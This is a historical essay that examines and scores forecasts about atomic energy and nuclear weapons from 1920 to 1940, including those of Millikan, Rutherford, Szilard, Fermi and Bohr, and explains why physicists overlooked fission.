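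Enrico Fermi was 21 and almost unknown when he wrote *Masses in the theory of relativity* (Fermi, 1923), an appendix for the Italian translation of a book on relativity. He argued that the link between mass and energy mattered more than the theory's stranger results about space and time. He wrote that the energy in one gram of matter would run a thousand-horsepower motor for more than three years (the true figure is about 3.8 years).

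Fermi saw no way to release the energy in matter, "at least in the near future", and added that one would hope not to find one, because the explosion would blow the discoverer to pieces. He was writing about the complete conversion of matter into energy, which nobody can yet do in bulk, so on that reading he was right. If he meant atomic energy in general, his forecast held until 1942, when he ran the first chain reaction and was not injured.

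He also worked through Aston's case of hydrogen and helium, but the published arithmetic is wrong. The English translation gives the energy as about six billion calories for every four grams of helium, while the masses he used imply about 600 billion. His conclusion that nuclear bonds are millions of times stronger than chemical ones still holds.

### Millikan's denial

Robert Millikan, who headed the California Institute of Technology, used the same atomic weights to argue that atomic energy would never amount to much. He was also motivated by anger at people who encouraged fear of science, above all Soddy. Badash and colleagues describe how the Bishop of Ripon jokingly proposed in 1927 that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years.

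In *Available Energy*, a lecture to industrial chemists in New York, Millikan (1928) started from the sound premise that a nucleus can release energy by breaking up only if the pieces weigh less than the original. By 1927 Aston had measured enough elements to draw a smooth curve of their masses. Millikan calculated from it that no element with an atomic weight below about 100 could release energy by throwing out an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Those elements make up more than 99 percent of matter. He said people might learn to break them apart but would always have to supply the energy themselves.

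This was largely correct, and an advance on Rutherford, Soddy and Lodge, who had all supposed that common elements might hold energy like radium's. Millikan showed why most of these elements could not release it by decaying.

He was wrong about the heavy elements because he considered only the kind of break-up he already knew. He could also have used Aston's curve to work out that splitting a uranium nucleus into two medium-sized pieces would release far more energy. Badash and colleagues note that physicists knew the curve well enough to see this, yet nobody seems to have discussed it.

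His next premise, that radioactive elements are rare, was true, but he inferred too much from it when he said their energy might keep "the corner peanut and popcorn man going" in the larger towns, and no more. A rare fuel can still supply a lot of energy if each gram holds enough. At an efficiency of one third, the reactors that produced 9 percent of the world's electricity in 2025 split only about 360 metric tons of atoms.

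Millikan did consider fusion in the lecture, though Badash and colleagues also say that he ignored it. He called the energy from turning the oceans' hydrogen into heavier elements "practically unlimited", then ruled it out because of his own research into cosmic rays, the radiation that reaches the earth from space. He and a colleague had measured how quickly water absorbs these rays and found three groups, with absorption rates of 0.35, 0.08 and 0.04 per metre. They then calculated the rates to expect if the rays came from hydrogen suddenly forming helium, oxygen and silicon: 0.30, 0.08 and 0.04. Millikan had "no doubt whatever" that he was detecting the birth of atoms. Since the rays are as strong at midnight as at noon, they could not come from the sun. He concluded that atoms form only in the extreme cold between the stars, where people could never copy the process.

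The close match of numbers was a coincidence. Cosmic rays are mostly fast charged particles, as the physicist Arthur Compton argued in 1932 after finding that their strength varies with latitude. Kevles describes Compton's public falling-out with Millikan in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's*. But Millikan could have found a flaw in his argument without new measurements. He accepted that stars might destroy matter completely, and explained that nobody detected the resulting rays because the star's own bulk absorbed them. The sun's bulk would also absorb the rays from fusion, so their absence didn't show whether fusion was happening inside it.

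His last premise was that nature has safeguards, which in 1928 he called "fool-proof features". In an address reported in the Waikato Times's *Science Will Save Mankind* (1930), he told people who feared an atomic catastrophe to "sleep in peace", because man was powerless to do the earth "any titanic physical damage". If he meant that man could not blow up the whole planet, he was right, and the stability of common elements is a good reason to think so. But that stability does not protect against a bomb, which needs only a few kilograms of a rare element. He also forecast in that address that science was abolishing war.

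People who want to discredit experts often quote a neater version of Millikan's forecast. Trellis's *Quote for Sept. 23, 2010* (2010) quotes him as saying that there is "no likelihood man can ever tap the power of the atom", and John C. Wright, in *Trust the Science!*, prints a longer form beside remarks by Einstein and Rutherford. Neither wording is in the 1928 lecture, where Millikan said there was "not even a remote likelihood" of tapping the energy of fusion and used the phrase "Utopian dream" for the break-up of common elements. He was mostly right about common elements, and his claim about fusion still holds for power stations, although not for bombs. His main mistake was about uranium, which the popular quotation does not mention.

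### Birkenhead and Churchill

Two British politicians used the physicists' calculations to make forecasts for general readers. Lord Birkenhead (1930), in *The World in 2030*, wrote that, according to the best scientific opinion, physicists would solve the problem of limitless cheap power before 2030. He put the energy in the atoms of a pound of water at ten million horsepower-hours, which is within about 20 percent of the figure for fusing its hydrogen. His deadline is three years away, and the forecast will almost certainly fail.

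In *Fifty Years Hence* (1931), Winston Churchill, working from a draft by the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, wrote that new sources of power "vastly more important than any we yet know" would surely be discovered. He wrote that fusing the hydrogen in a pound of water into helium would run a thousand-horsepower engine for a year. The fusion would in fact release enough energy to do this, with about 28 percent of it left over.

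Churchill also imagined a 600-horsepower engine that weighed twenty pounds and carried fuel for a thousand hours in a tank the size of a fountain pen (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Fifty Years Hence*, 2011). The fuel would fit, since about 20 grams of uranium, or one cubic centimetre, holds enough energy if all of it splits. But the engine would not work, because a reactor needs a critical mass of fuel, and heavy shielding to protect anyone nearby.

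Churchill wrote that all that was missing was "the match to set the bonfire alight". His fuel was hydrogen, and the match for it turned out to be a fission bomb. Graham Farmelo, writing in HuffPost, identifies the match as the neutron, which Chadwick discovered a few months after Churchill wrote. That fits the history of uranium, but neutrons do not ignite hydrogen.

Churchill's timing counts as "not stated". His title might suggest 1981, but he was describing what the next half-century might bring and did not say that atomic power would arrive at the end of it. According to Mental Floss's *Winston Churchill's 1932 Predictions for 50 Years Hence*, he extended recent trends because he thought change had become too fast for the other method, looking for a similar period in the past.

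In the scores below, Eddington's account of the stars is included for comparison, and Millikan has a row for each of his three claims.

| Forecast | Direction | Technical magnitude | Social magnitude | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddington, 1920 (stars) | Right | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Right |
| Eddington, 1920 (human use) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Right for bombs, not yet for power |
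| Aston, 1922 | Right | Right | Wrong | Not stated | Right for bombs, not yet for power |
| Vernadsky, 1922 | Right | Not stated | Wrong | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fermi, 1923 (complete conversion, near future) | Right | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Millikan, 1928 (no useful energy from heavy atoms) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not stated | Wrong |
| Millikan, 1928 (no use of fusion) | Wrong for bombs, right so far for power | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong |
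| Millikan, 1930 (no titanic damage) | Right for the planet, wrong for cities | Not stated | Wrong | Not stated | Right for the planet, wrong for cities |
| Birkenhead, 1930 | Open until 2030 | Right | Open until 2030 | Open until 2030 | Not yet |
| Churchill, 1931 | Right | Right | Wrong so far | Not stated | Right for bombs, not yet for power |

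## 1932 to 1938: the denials of leading physicists, and Szilard's chain reaction

Early in 1932, two discoveries at Rutherford's Cavendish Laboratory gave physicists new ways to reach the nucleus. James Chadwick identified the neutron, which nuclei do not repel. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that used a high voltage to fire protons at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei, which flew apart with far more energy than the proton had carried.

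The Sunday newspaper Reynolds's Illustrated News broke the story of the lithium experiment on 1 May. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, the newspaper told readers that the electrical power available to mankind might be "multiplied 160 times", and Rutherford admitted to its reporter that his conclusions were "fairly correct". The Sunday Express reassured readers that the world was still safe. Another story, quoted by Badash and colleagues, looked forward to "the complete abolition of irksome manual labour".

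The figure of 160 probably came from the experiment. Each split releases about 17 million electron volts, while a proton accelerated through 100,000 volts carries only 100,000 electron volts, so a proton that splits a nucleus releases about 170 times its own energy. The newspaper seems to have applied a ratio like this to the whole electricity supply, ignoring the protons that missed.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

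Nearly all the protons missed. Rutherford later estimated that about one in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton is accelerated through a million volts, 100 million of them carry 100 trillion electron volts. The one split releases 17 million, about one six-millionth of the energy supplied, and the other protons only heat the lithium. The splits would release as much energy as the beam supplied only if about one proton in 17 split a nucleus.

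Rutherford had this kind of experiment in mind when he spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933, but reports of the speech differ in ways that affect how his forecast is scored. Badash and colleagues quote the fullest version, in which anyone who says we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. The Times report, as quoted in Backreaction's *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* (2011), lacked this condition but included his reasoning that a proton might occasionally release much more energy than it carried, but on average there was nothing to gain "in this way". Nature shortened the warning to "the merest moonshine".

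The story had lost both the condition and the reasoning by the time it reached New Zealand. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved that the hope of releasing "the mighty energy of nature" was moonshine. It also said that scientists had split the atom into at least eighty constituents.

The fullest version is right, since nobody could have built a reactor with the means and knowledge of 1933, and nobody has since built a power station that works by firing protons at lithium. But a forecast with this condition is easy to get right, because it stops applying as soon as someone learns something new. The public could not use it to judge whether atomic energy would arrive in ten years or never.

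Rutherford did sometimes go further. In an undated statement, he said that people can't control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, and added a forecast that proved wrong: "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". The notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quote the statement from a 1939 biography of Rutherford.

The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford did not mean his denials. In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw a dreadful new weapon and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" it. Some evidence suggests that Rutherford privately suspected more than he said. At a Royal Society social event around 1930, he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclei might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this seriously, though Badash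 and colleagues find it hard to tell whether Rutherford's remark was more than idle talk.

Rutherford also left the question open in a lecture in January 1936. He repeated that accelerators used more energy than they released. But Fermi's group in Rome had found that slow neutrons were especially good at transforming nuclei. Rutherford said this opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce many slow neutrons with little energy, and fission later provided the neutrons.

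This lecture is good evidence that Rutherford had an open mind. It is poor evidence that he was deliberately concealing anything, since a man trying to delay a weapon would hardly tell a public audience which missing piece to look for. Irritation with the newspapers is enough to explain his 1933 remark, and he had complained elsewhere about "loose and uninformed talk" of the dangers of science.

### The other denials, and some better guesses

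The American press asked other scientists what they thought of Rutherford's speech. The physicist I. I. Rabi and the chemists Victor La Mer and Samuel Lind agreed with him. H. H. Sheldon, who chaired the physics department at New York University, did not believe that the discovery of "new and fundamental principles" had ended. He offered no mechanism, but his reason for doubting Rutherford was sensible, because Rutherford's calculation covered only processes physicists already knew.

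Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure whether atomic power would ever succeed but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". He was wrong about that, because better aim doesn't stop a proton from losing energy to the electrons around the nuclei as it passes through lithium. The proton usually becomes too slow to split a nucleus before it meets one. Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin planned to accelerate the particles using lightning on a Swiss mountain.

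When Albert Einstein visited Pittsburgh in December 1934, a local newspaper reported in a headline that he had "spiked" hopes of atomic energy and called the effort fruitless. The headline writer chose the wording, so it may not reflect what Einstein meant. The forecast as printed was proved wrong eight years later, when the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction.

In 1920 Eddington thought the stars made the dream of controlling atomic energy seem a little nearer. By 1935 he was writing that its practical use could not be "more than a dream for idle moments", though he still worried about what unlimited energy would do in a war.

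Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, gave a more technical argument in January 1936. He said a nucleus might throw out several pieces or even explode if particles struck it with much more energy than any machine could then give them. He did not think this would lead to practical power, and added that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". He was wrong that breaking up a nucleus required such energetic particles. A slow neutron can split a nucleus of uranium-235, because absorbing the neutron gives the nucleus enough energy.

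Shortly before fission was discovered, H. C. Dickinson of the US National Bureau of Standards was still calling atomic energy "possible, but unattainable practically". He calculated that a pound of matter, completely converted to energy, would run a thousand-horsepower motor from the birth of Christ until six months after George Washington's birth. This was right to within a year, since the correct answer is about 1,732 years. Like Rutherford, he was pessimistic because accelerators were inefficient, but he drew a general conclusion about atomic energy from their inefficiency.

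The Soviet physicist Lev Landau avoided this mistake. According to Badash and colleagues, when he was asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons release more neutrons, "one is all set". Landau had no evidence then that such a reaction existed, but he knew what discovery should change his mind. Experimenters in Paris and New York found the reaction in uranium in early 1939.

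Frédéric Joliot-Curie was more confident but less precise. He and his wife, Irène, discovered in 1934 that bombardment could make ordinary elements radioactive. In his Nobel lecture the next year, he said that scientists who could build and break up elements at will would also learn to produce "transformations of an explosive character", which he compared to chemical chain reactions. He was right about the chain reaction, but he did not say which particle would carry it from one nucleus to the next.

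### Szilard finds the mechanism but not the element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin soon after the Reichstag fire, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he realized that atomic energy would be practical with an element whose nuclei released two neutrons for each one they absorbed. A large enough mass of that element could sustain a chain reaction without an accelerator.

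Szilard told this story around 1960, and it is uncertain when the events took place. Some accounts date them to 12 September 1933, the day after the speech, while BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* puts them in early October. The evidence that he had the idea doesn't rest on his memory alone, because he filed his first patent application on 12 March 1934.

Five days later he sent some pages of Wells's novel to Hugo Hirst of Britain's General Electric Company. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, but he had reason to believe that writers might forecast the industrial uses of the new physics better than scientists. He granted that physicists had conclusive arguments against creating new sources of energy at present, but he was "not so sure whether they do not miss the point". His criticism was fair, because the physicists' arguments, though sound, were about the wrong process.

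Szilard did not yet have the right process either. His first candidate was beryllium. The published masses suggested that a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could break into, so its breakup should release energy. Szilard supposed that the breakup needed a neutron to trigger it. A beryllium nucleus is actually lighter than those pieces by about one part in 5,000. The physicist Hans Bethe later found that the published mass of helium was wrong by enough to reverse the comparison.

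His secret patent contains more mistakes. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who examines it on his blog Restricted Data, calls its details "a confused mess". Szilard's main example used two reactions in turn:

- Carbon-12 absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and releases a single neutron.
- Beryllium-9 absorbs the single neutron and releases a bound pair.

Together these would give about 3.3 million electron volts, a sixtieth of the energy of one fission. But two neutrons don't stay bound. Even if they did, each step would produce only one new particle, so the chain could continue but not grow. Szilard also described a version in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two separate ones. That chain could grow in principle, except that each step uses about 1.7 million electron volts, so the neutrons soon become too slow to continue it.

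Szilard came closer to the truth in an early draft. He described chains of ordinary single neutrons and said they would need an element heavy enough to release energy by breaking into parts. He gave uranium and thorium as examples, but removed the passage from the final version. Wellerstein doubts that Szilard expected uranium to split, since the draft cites only its ordinary radioactive decay. Elsewhere, the patent mentions uranium only as a possible source of X-rays.

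Wellerstein concludes that physicists had good reason not to take the patent seriously, and that its value was in preparing Szilard for fission. A reader of the article replied that this is too harsh, because Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that multiple neutrons might exist. Rutherford's suggestion makes Szilard's assumption more reasonable, though it was still wrong.

Szilard wrote to Cockcroft in May 1936 that industrial uses of nuclear physics would be very limited without a heavy form of the neutron. Nobody has found a heavy neutron that could do what he wanted, and reactors work without one. So Szilard too made a mistaken denial, although he had already seen the importance of a neutron chain reaction.

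Szilard found little support. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". Szilard wanted £2,000 to pay someone to test all 92 elements. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. Testing every element was a better plan than the patent because it did not require Szilard to guess the right one. It would have included uranium, and when he finally tested uranium in 1939, he and a colleague detected its neutrons in one afternoon.

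Rutherford was no more encouraging. Szilard proposed to him a chain in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium, producing more alpha particles. As with the accelerator, nearly all the charged particles would miss. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told his friend Edward Teller. Badash and colleagues suggest that the rebuff may have turned his attention to neutrons. But in 1936 Szilard dated a short interview with Rutherford to 1934, when he was already applying for patents involving neutrons. If this was the same meeting, Szilard already had a better scheme than the one Rutherford rejected.

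Szilard wanted to keep the patent secret because he believed a chain reaction could cause violent explosions. British law allowed this only if he assigned it to the government, so he gave it to the Admiralty. Meanwhile he looked for another element and became interested in indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should after neutrons struck it. He wondered whether the neutrons were splitting it, but experiments at Rochester, New York, in 1938 showed that they were not.

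On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. The next day, in Berlin, Hahn and Strassmann submitted the paper that reported finding barium in uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled London on the 26th to cancel his letter.

Szilard's idea of a chain reaction should be scored separately from his choice of elements. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report for an institute concerned with the risks of AI, correctly counts the chain reaction among his successful predictions, but his predictions about beryllium and indium failed. Beryllium was still useful to him. In 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers found that it gives off slow neutrons when exposed to radium's gamma rays, and he used this source in his 1939 test of uranium.

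Almost none of these forecasters gave a date or a size, so the table below lists only the direction and mechanism of each forecast, and any condition the forecaster attached.

| Forecast | Condition | Direction | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds's Illustrated News, 1932 | None | Right | Wrong |
| Rutherford, 1933 (fullest version) | Present means and knowledge | Right | Right |
| Rutherford, undated ("not likely ever") | None | Wrong | Not stated |
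| Rabi, La Mer and Lind, 1933 | Same as Rutherford, 1933 | Right | Right |
| Sheldon, 1933 | None | Right | Not stated |
| Lawrence, 1933 | None | Not stated | Wrong |
| Szilard, 1934 (neutron chain reaction) | A suitable element | Right | Right |
| Szilard, 1934 to 1938 (beryllium, indium) | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Landau, 1934 | A neutron reaction that releases neutrons | Right | Right |
| Einstein, 1934 (from a headline) | None reported | Wrong | Not stated |
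| Eddington, 1935 | None | Wrong | Not stated |
| Joliot-Curie, 1935 | None | Right | Right |
| Bohr, 1936 | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Rutherford, 1936 | A cheap supply of slow neutrons | Right | Right |
| Szilard, 1936 (limited industrial use) | No heavy neutrons | Wrong | Wrong |
| Dickinson, about 1938 | None | Wrong | Wrong |

### Why almost nobody foresaw fission

Szilard was looking for an element that released energy and extra neutrons when a neutron struck it. Physicists already knew enough to see that uranium would release both if it split in two.

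Physicists could have calculated the energy released by fission from the masses of nuclei before fission was discovered. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, notes that Werner Heisenberg worked out the general pattern of nuclear binding energy, with its peak near iron, in 1933. By 1936 Carl von Weizsäcker in Leipzig and Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher at Cornell had a formula that matched the measured masses well. Anyone who used it to compare a uranium nucleus with two nuclei half its size would have found that splitting it would release about 200 million electron volts. Pearson finds no sign that anyone realized this before the discovery.

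The extra neutrons followed from the same pattern, because heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than lighter ones. A uranium-235 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron contains 92 protons and 144 neutrons. It can split into barium, with 56 protons, and krypton, with 36. But the heaviest stable forms of those elements have only 82 and 50 neutrons, leaving 12 extra. Most of these later turn into protons inside the fragments, but two or three usually escape.

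Physicists had a strong reason to think that uranium could not split, so they didn't make these calculations. In 1928 George Gamow had explained how an alpha particle escapes a nucleus even though it seems to lack the energy to cross the surrounding electrical barrier. The chance of escape falls steeply as the product of the two pieces' charges rises. That product is 2 × 90, or 180, for an alpha particle leaving uranium, and 46 × 46, or 2,116, for two equal halves. By this reasoning, Pearson says, a neutron would be 10⁴⁵³ times less likely to split uranium in half than to make it emit an alpha particle. Meitner and Frisch wrote in 1939 that physicists had considered much lighter products before, but had "always rejected" them "for physical reasons".

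Gamow's calculation treated the fragment as a ready-made lump that had to break out of a nucleus that otherwise kept its shape. In 1936 Bohr replaced this picture with one in which an incoming neutron shares its energy among all the particles of the nucleus. This was an essential step towards explaining fission, but when he and Fritz Kalckar considered how such a nucleus might vibrate, they treated it as an elastic solid rather than a drop of liquid, which can stretch until it breaks. Bohr had written his first scientific paper on the behaviour of liquid drops, and when Frisch explained fission to him, he exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we have all been!"

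In *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* (1934), Fermi reported that uranium became radioactive in several ways when neutrons struck it. He showed that one kind of activity, with a half-life of 13 minutes, did not come from uranium or any of the elements just below it, and concluded that he had probably made a new, heavier element. The chemist Ida Noddack objected in print that he had not ruled out the much lighter elements. In the translation given by Ptak (2012), she wrote that the nucleus might break into "several large fragments", which would be forms of known elements.

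She was right, and Fermi's group knew of her paper but did not act on it. Her reputation may have been one reason. She and her husband had discovered the element rhenium, but they had also claimed to have found element 43. The German Chemical Society (GDCh) says that other scientists strongly disputed this claim because the couple could not reproduce their result. Fermi's colleague Emilio Segrè later suggested that the disputed claim made the group suspicious of her. By coincidence, the activity that Fermi attributed to a new heavy element came from element 43, which fission had produced in his uranium.

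Noddack was criticizing a chemical test, not proposing a source of power, so her suggestion was not a forecast of atomic energy. Szilard was looking for one but did not know of her paper, which had appeared in a journal few physicists read. Pearson thinks he would certainly have followed up her suggestion if he had known of it. If he had combined it with the table of masses, he would have found the element he was looking for in 1934.

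Several experimenters also came close to finding fission by accident:

- **Rome:** Fermi's group used an instrument that could have detected the fragments, but they wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil to block its natural alpha particles, and the foil stopped the fragments too.
- **Other laboratories:** some groups apparently saw the large electrical pulses that fragments cause and blamed faulty electronics.
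- **Berlin:** Strassmann thought he had found barium in 1936, but Meitner told him to leave such questions to the physicists and throw the results away.
- **Paris:** in 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić found a product that behaved like lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, but they looked for a heavier element with similar chemistry.

Segrè and another member of Fermi's team, Edoardo Amaldi, each later said that physicists could have discovered fission as early as 1935. Bohr would then have known about fission before he said that atomic power was becoming more remote.

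## 1939 to 1945: estimates of whether a bomb was possible, how soon and how large

Niels Bohr heard about fission from Otto Frisch on 3 January 1939, a few days before he sailed for the United States, and within a month most American nuclear physicists knew. At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about it in a newspaper and told his colleague Robert Oppenheimer, who "proved" that fission was impossible with the kind of argument about electrical barriers that had misled physicists for years. A few hours later Oppenheimer saw the large pulses from splitting uranium on Alvarez's oscilloscope. Within minutes, according to Badash and colleagues, he was suggesting that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs.

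A chain reaction needs those neutrons, and in January nobody had detected any. John Dunning, whose team at Columbia University confirmed fission on the night of 25 January, wrote in his notebook "Here is real atomic energy!" and added the next day that extra neutrons, if they existed, could keep a reaction going. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction to Frisch, Frisch decided that fission must release too few neutrons, because otherwise no uranium deposits would be left in the ground. Rutherford had once argued in the same way from the age of the planet, and both arguments were weak evidence against a reactor.

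### Szilard's ranking and Fermi's ten percent

On 25 January 1939 Szilard told the investment banker Lewis Strauss that he did not think nuclear power would pay. He thought fission might make it possible to produce radioactive elements on a large scale, which would be useful in medicine, and unfortunately also atomic bombs. Reactors now make radioactive elements for hospitals, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years after he said this. He was too pessimistic about power, since power stations have sold electricity from reactors since the 1950s.

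Fermi's forecast from the same weeks is much better known. Szilard wanted physicists to hide any work on chain reactions from Germany, and around the start of February he asked I. I. Rabi to propose this to Fermi. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to ask him what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that a ten percent chance of dying is not remote.

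The story comes from Szilard, who recorded it on tape around 1960, about 21 years after the event. It was published in 1968, after both he and Fermi had died. Hindsight may therefore have influenced the exact words.

By Szilard's account, Fermi's ten percent was the chance that uranium fission would emit neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. The chance of a bomb would have been lower. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a recent retelling, applies the figure to chain reactions alone and leaves out the question about neutrons. The omission matters because that question was still open in February 1939 and had been answered by March.

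Szilard may not have thought the odds much better himself. In a letter of 15 August 1939, written long before the tape, he recalled realizing in January that there was "a remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium. Either he later attributed his own phrase to Fermi or the two men roughly agreed. They disagreed about how to act. Szilard remembered that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought they should assume it was real and take precautions. They also disagreed about weapons. According to *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers 2002), Szilard believed that a bomb could be built, while Fermi thought it unlikely.

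Fermi's ten percent forecast is hard to score. He thought a chain reaction was unlikely, yet he ran one himself in December 1942. But a good forecaster's ten percent events should happen one time in ten, and a single case can't show whether this was one of those times.

### Neutrons in the spring

Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia on 3 March, and Fermi's group found them in a separate experiment. A team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published the result first. Fermi later recalled that a slightly higher or lower number of neutrons per fission could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. Columbia's estimate was about two, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). The Paris team published a figure of 3.5 on 22 April, whereas the correct figure is about 2.5.

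A *Memorandum* (1939) among Szilard's papers, dated the next day, described it as "almost certain" that the number was about two and proposed experiments to find out whether fast neutrons could sustain the reaction, which nobody yet knew. A reactor can run on slowed neutrons, but Szilard thought a very powerful bomb would need fast ones.

The Paris figure was too high, and it alarmed more people than Columbia's more cautious one. On 24 April two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. In the Soviet Union the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that it was now possible to build a bomb that would destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed about 12 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about two kilometres, so Tamm's radius was about five times too large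 for the first bombs. The largest hydrogen bombs later exceeded his radius.

In London the physicist George Thomson thought uranium had an even chance of working as a power source and was far less likely to work as an explosive. Even so, he persuaded the government to look into buying Belgium's stock of uranium. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe anyone could make a bomb.

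Frederick Lindemann, who had helped Churchill forecast atomic engines in 1931, usually disagreed with Tizard but agreed with him on this. In August 1939, at Lindemann's urging, Churchill wrote to the Secretary of State for Air that only a rare constituent of uranium would work and that extracting it would take many years. He added that the uranium would blow itself apart with a mild detonation before the reaction could become violent, so the result might be no more dangerous than existing explosives. Extraction was difficult, but bombs were built within six years and exploded with the force of thousands of tons of TNT.

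In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia told the US Navy that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive, though he thought this unlikely. The Navy was more interested in using uranium to power submarines. Pegram's figure was roughly right. Weight for weight, the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb released over 200,000 times the energy of TNT, and the plutonium in the first test bomb around four million times.

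### Was Bohr wrong?

In February 1939 Bohr worked out that slow neutrons were splitting only the rare isotope uranium-235. This explained why a lump of ordinary uranium did not explode, and suggested that a lump of uranium-235 would. On 16 April he discussed a bomb with several colleagues at Princeton, including Eugene Wigner and John Wheeler. He concluded that nobody could separate enough uranium-235 to build one, saying that "it would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb."

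Edward Teller later recalled that when Bohr saw the American project during the war, he said he had been right, since the Americans had turned the whole country into a factory. Bohr was less right than this story suggests. The project cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, which is enormous for a single weapon. But the United States produced goods and services worth about $820 billion from 1942 to 1945, so the bomb took around a quarter of one percent. Even for Britain, the same sum would have been less than a tenth of one year's output. The Americans also did not choose the cheapest route. They paid for several ways of separating uranium at once, and for a second set of factories to make plutonium.

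Bohr was therefore right that the main obstacle was industrial, when most people were still arguing about the physics, but he overestimated its size. If he had said that a bomb would need factories on the scale of a major industry, he would have made the best forecast of the year. Instead he concluded from the cost that nobody would pay it. He did not doubt that an explosion was possible. By the end of April he was telling the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy the surroundings of a laboratory for many miles.

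That spring, Fermi, Bohr and the French team thought a bomb was unlikely for many years, if ever. Weart judges them "entirely correct" about the bomb as people then imagined it, a mass of several tons of natural uranium, and adds that nobody had yet seriously considered isolating a large quantity of uranium-235. This defence works well for the French team but less well for Bohr, who had considered isolating uranium-235 and dismissed the idea. Like Rutherford's remark about present means and knowledge, the forecast depended on a condition that soon lapsed, though the physicists had expected it to last much longer.

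Badash and colleagues find that physicists generally had a similar attitude. Most expected that the next generation would make a weapon, if anyone did, and few thought one would matter in the coming war.

### A bomb too heavy to fly and a hole too wide to believe

The people who did expect a bomb had no good idea of its size. In February Oppenheimer speculated that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might "blow itself to hell". At the end of March Szilard wrote to the physicist Victor Weisskopf that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane but could easily go by boat. Wendell Furry of Harvard pictured a ball of uranium-235 a yard across, weighing about seven tons, and thought it very unlikely that anyone would ever make one.

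Szilard drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Einstein contributed to the draft, and Wigner and Teller probably did too. The letter treated a chain reaction as almost certain in the near future and a bomb as less certain. It warned that one bomb, taken into a harbour by ship, could wreck the entire port and some of the land around it, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. In a memorandum written two weeks later to go with the letter, Szilard wrote that a bomb would probably be too heavy to carry by air.

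Szilard was wrong to think that the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. The Hiroshima bomb weighed a little over four metric tons, and a B-29 could carry it. He made this mistake because he still pictured the weapon as a large mass of uranium. His forecast of the damage a bomb could do to a port was much better, and both of the cities the United States bombed were ports. He also wrote that it was "at present uncertain" whether fast neutrons would work, and asked for the experiments that would settle it.

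William Laurence of the New York Times was less careful. In May he wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 "would blow a hole in the earth 100 miles in diameter", reaching halfway to Philadelphia and a third of the way to Albany. A week earlier, physicists at the American Physical Society's meeting had given much lower estimates.

The largest bomb the United States ever tested, with a yield of 15 million tons of TNT, left a crater a little over a mile across in a coral reef in 1954. If a crater's width grows roughly as the cube root of the energy, Laurence's 100-mile hole would need about half a million times as much energy, equal to that from splitting every atom in some 400,000 metric tons of uranium-235. Laurence had already overstated the bomb's power when the writer C. P. Snow, who edited the magazine *Discovery*, wrote on the eve of war that people had always exaggerated the power of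 scientific weapons, "but it would be difficult to exaggerate this".

### From tons to kilograms

In early 1940 Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota separated a tiny sample of uranium-235, and tests at Columbia confirmed Bohr's theory about slow neutrons. At about the same time Frisch, now in Birmingham, asked Rudolf Peierls how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need, which few people had thought worth asking. Peierls had published a paper on critical mass the year before. He had hesitated to publish it, but went ahead because a chain reaction in ordinary uranium looked negligible and it seemed unlikely that anyone could separate uranium-235 in quantity.

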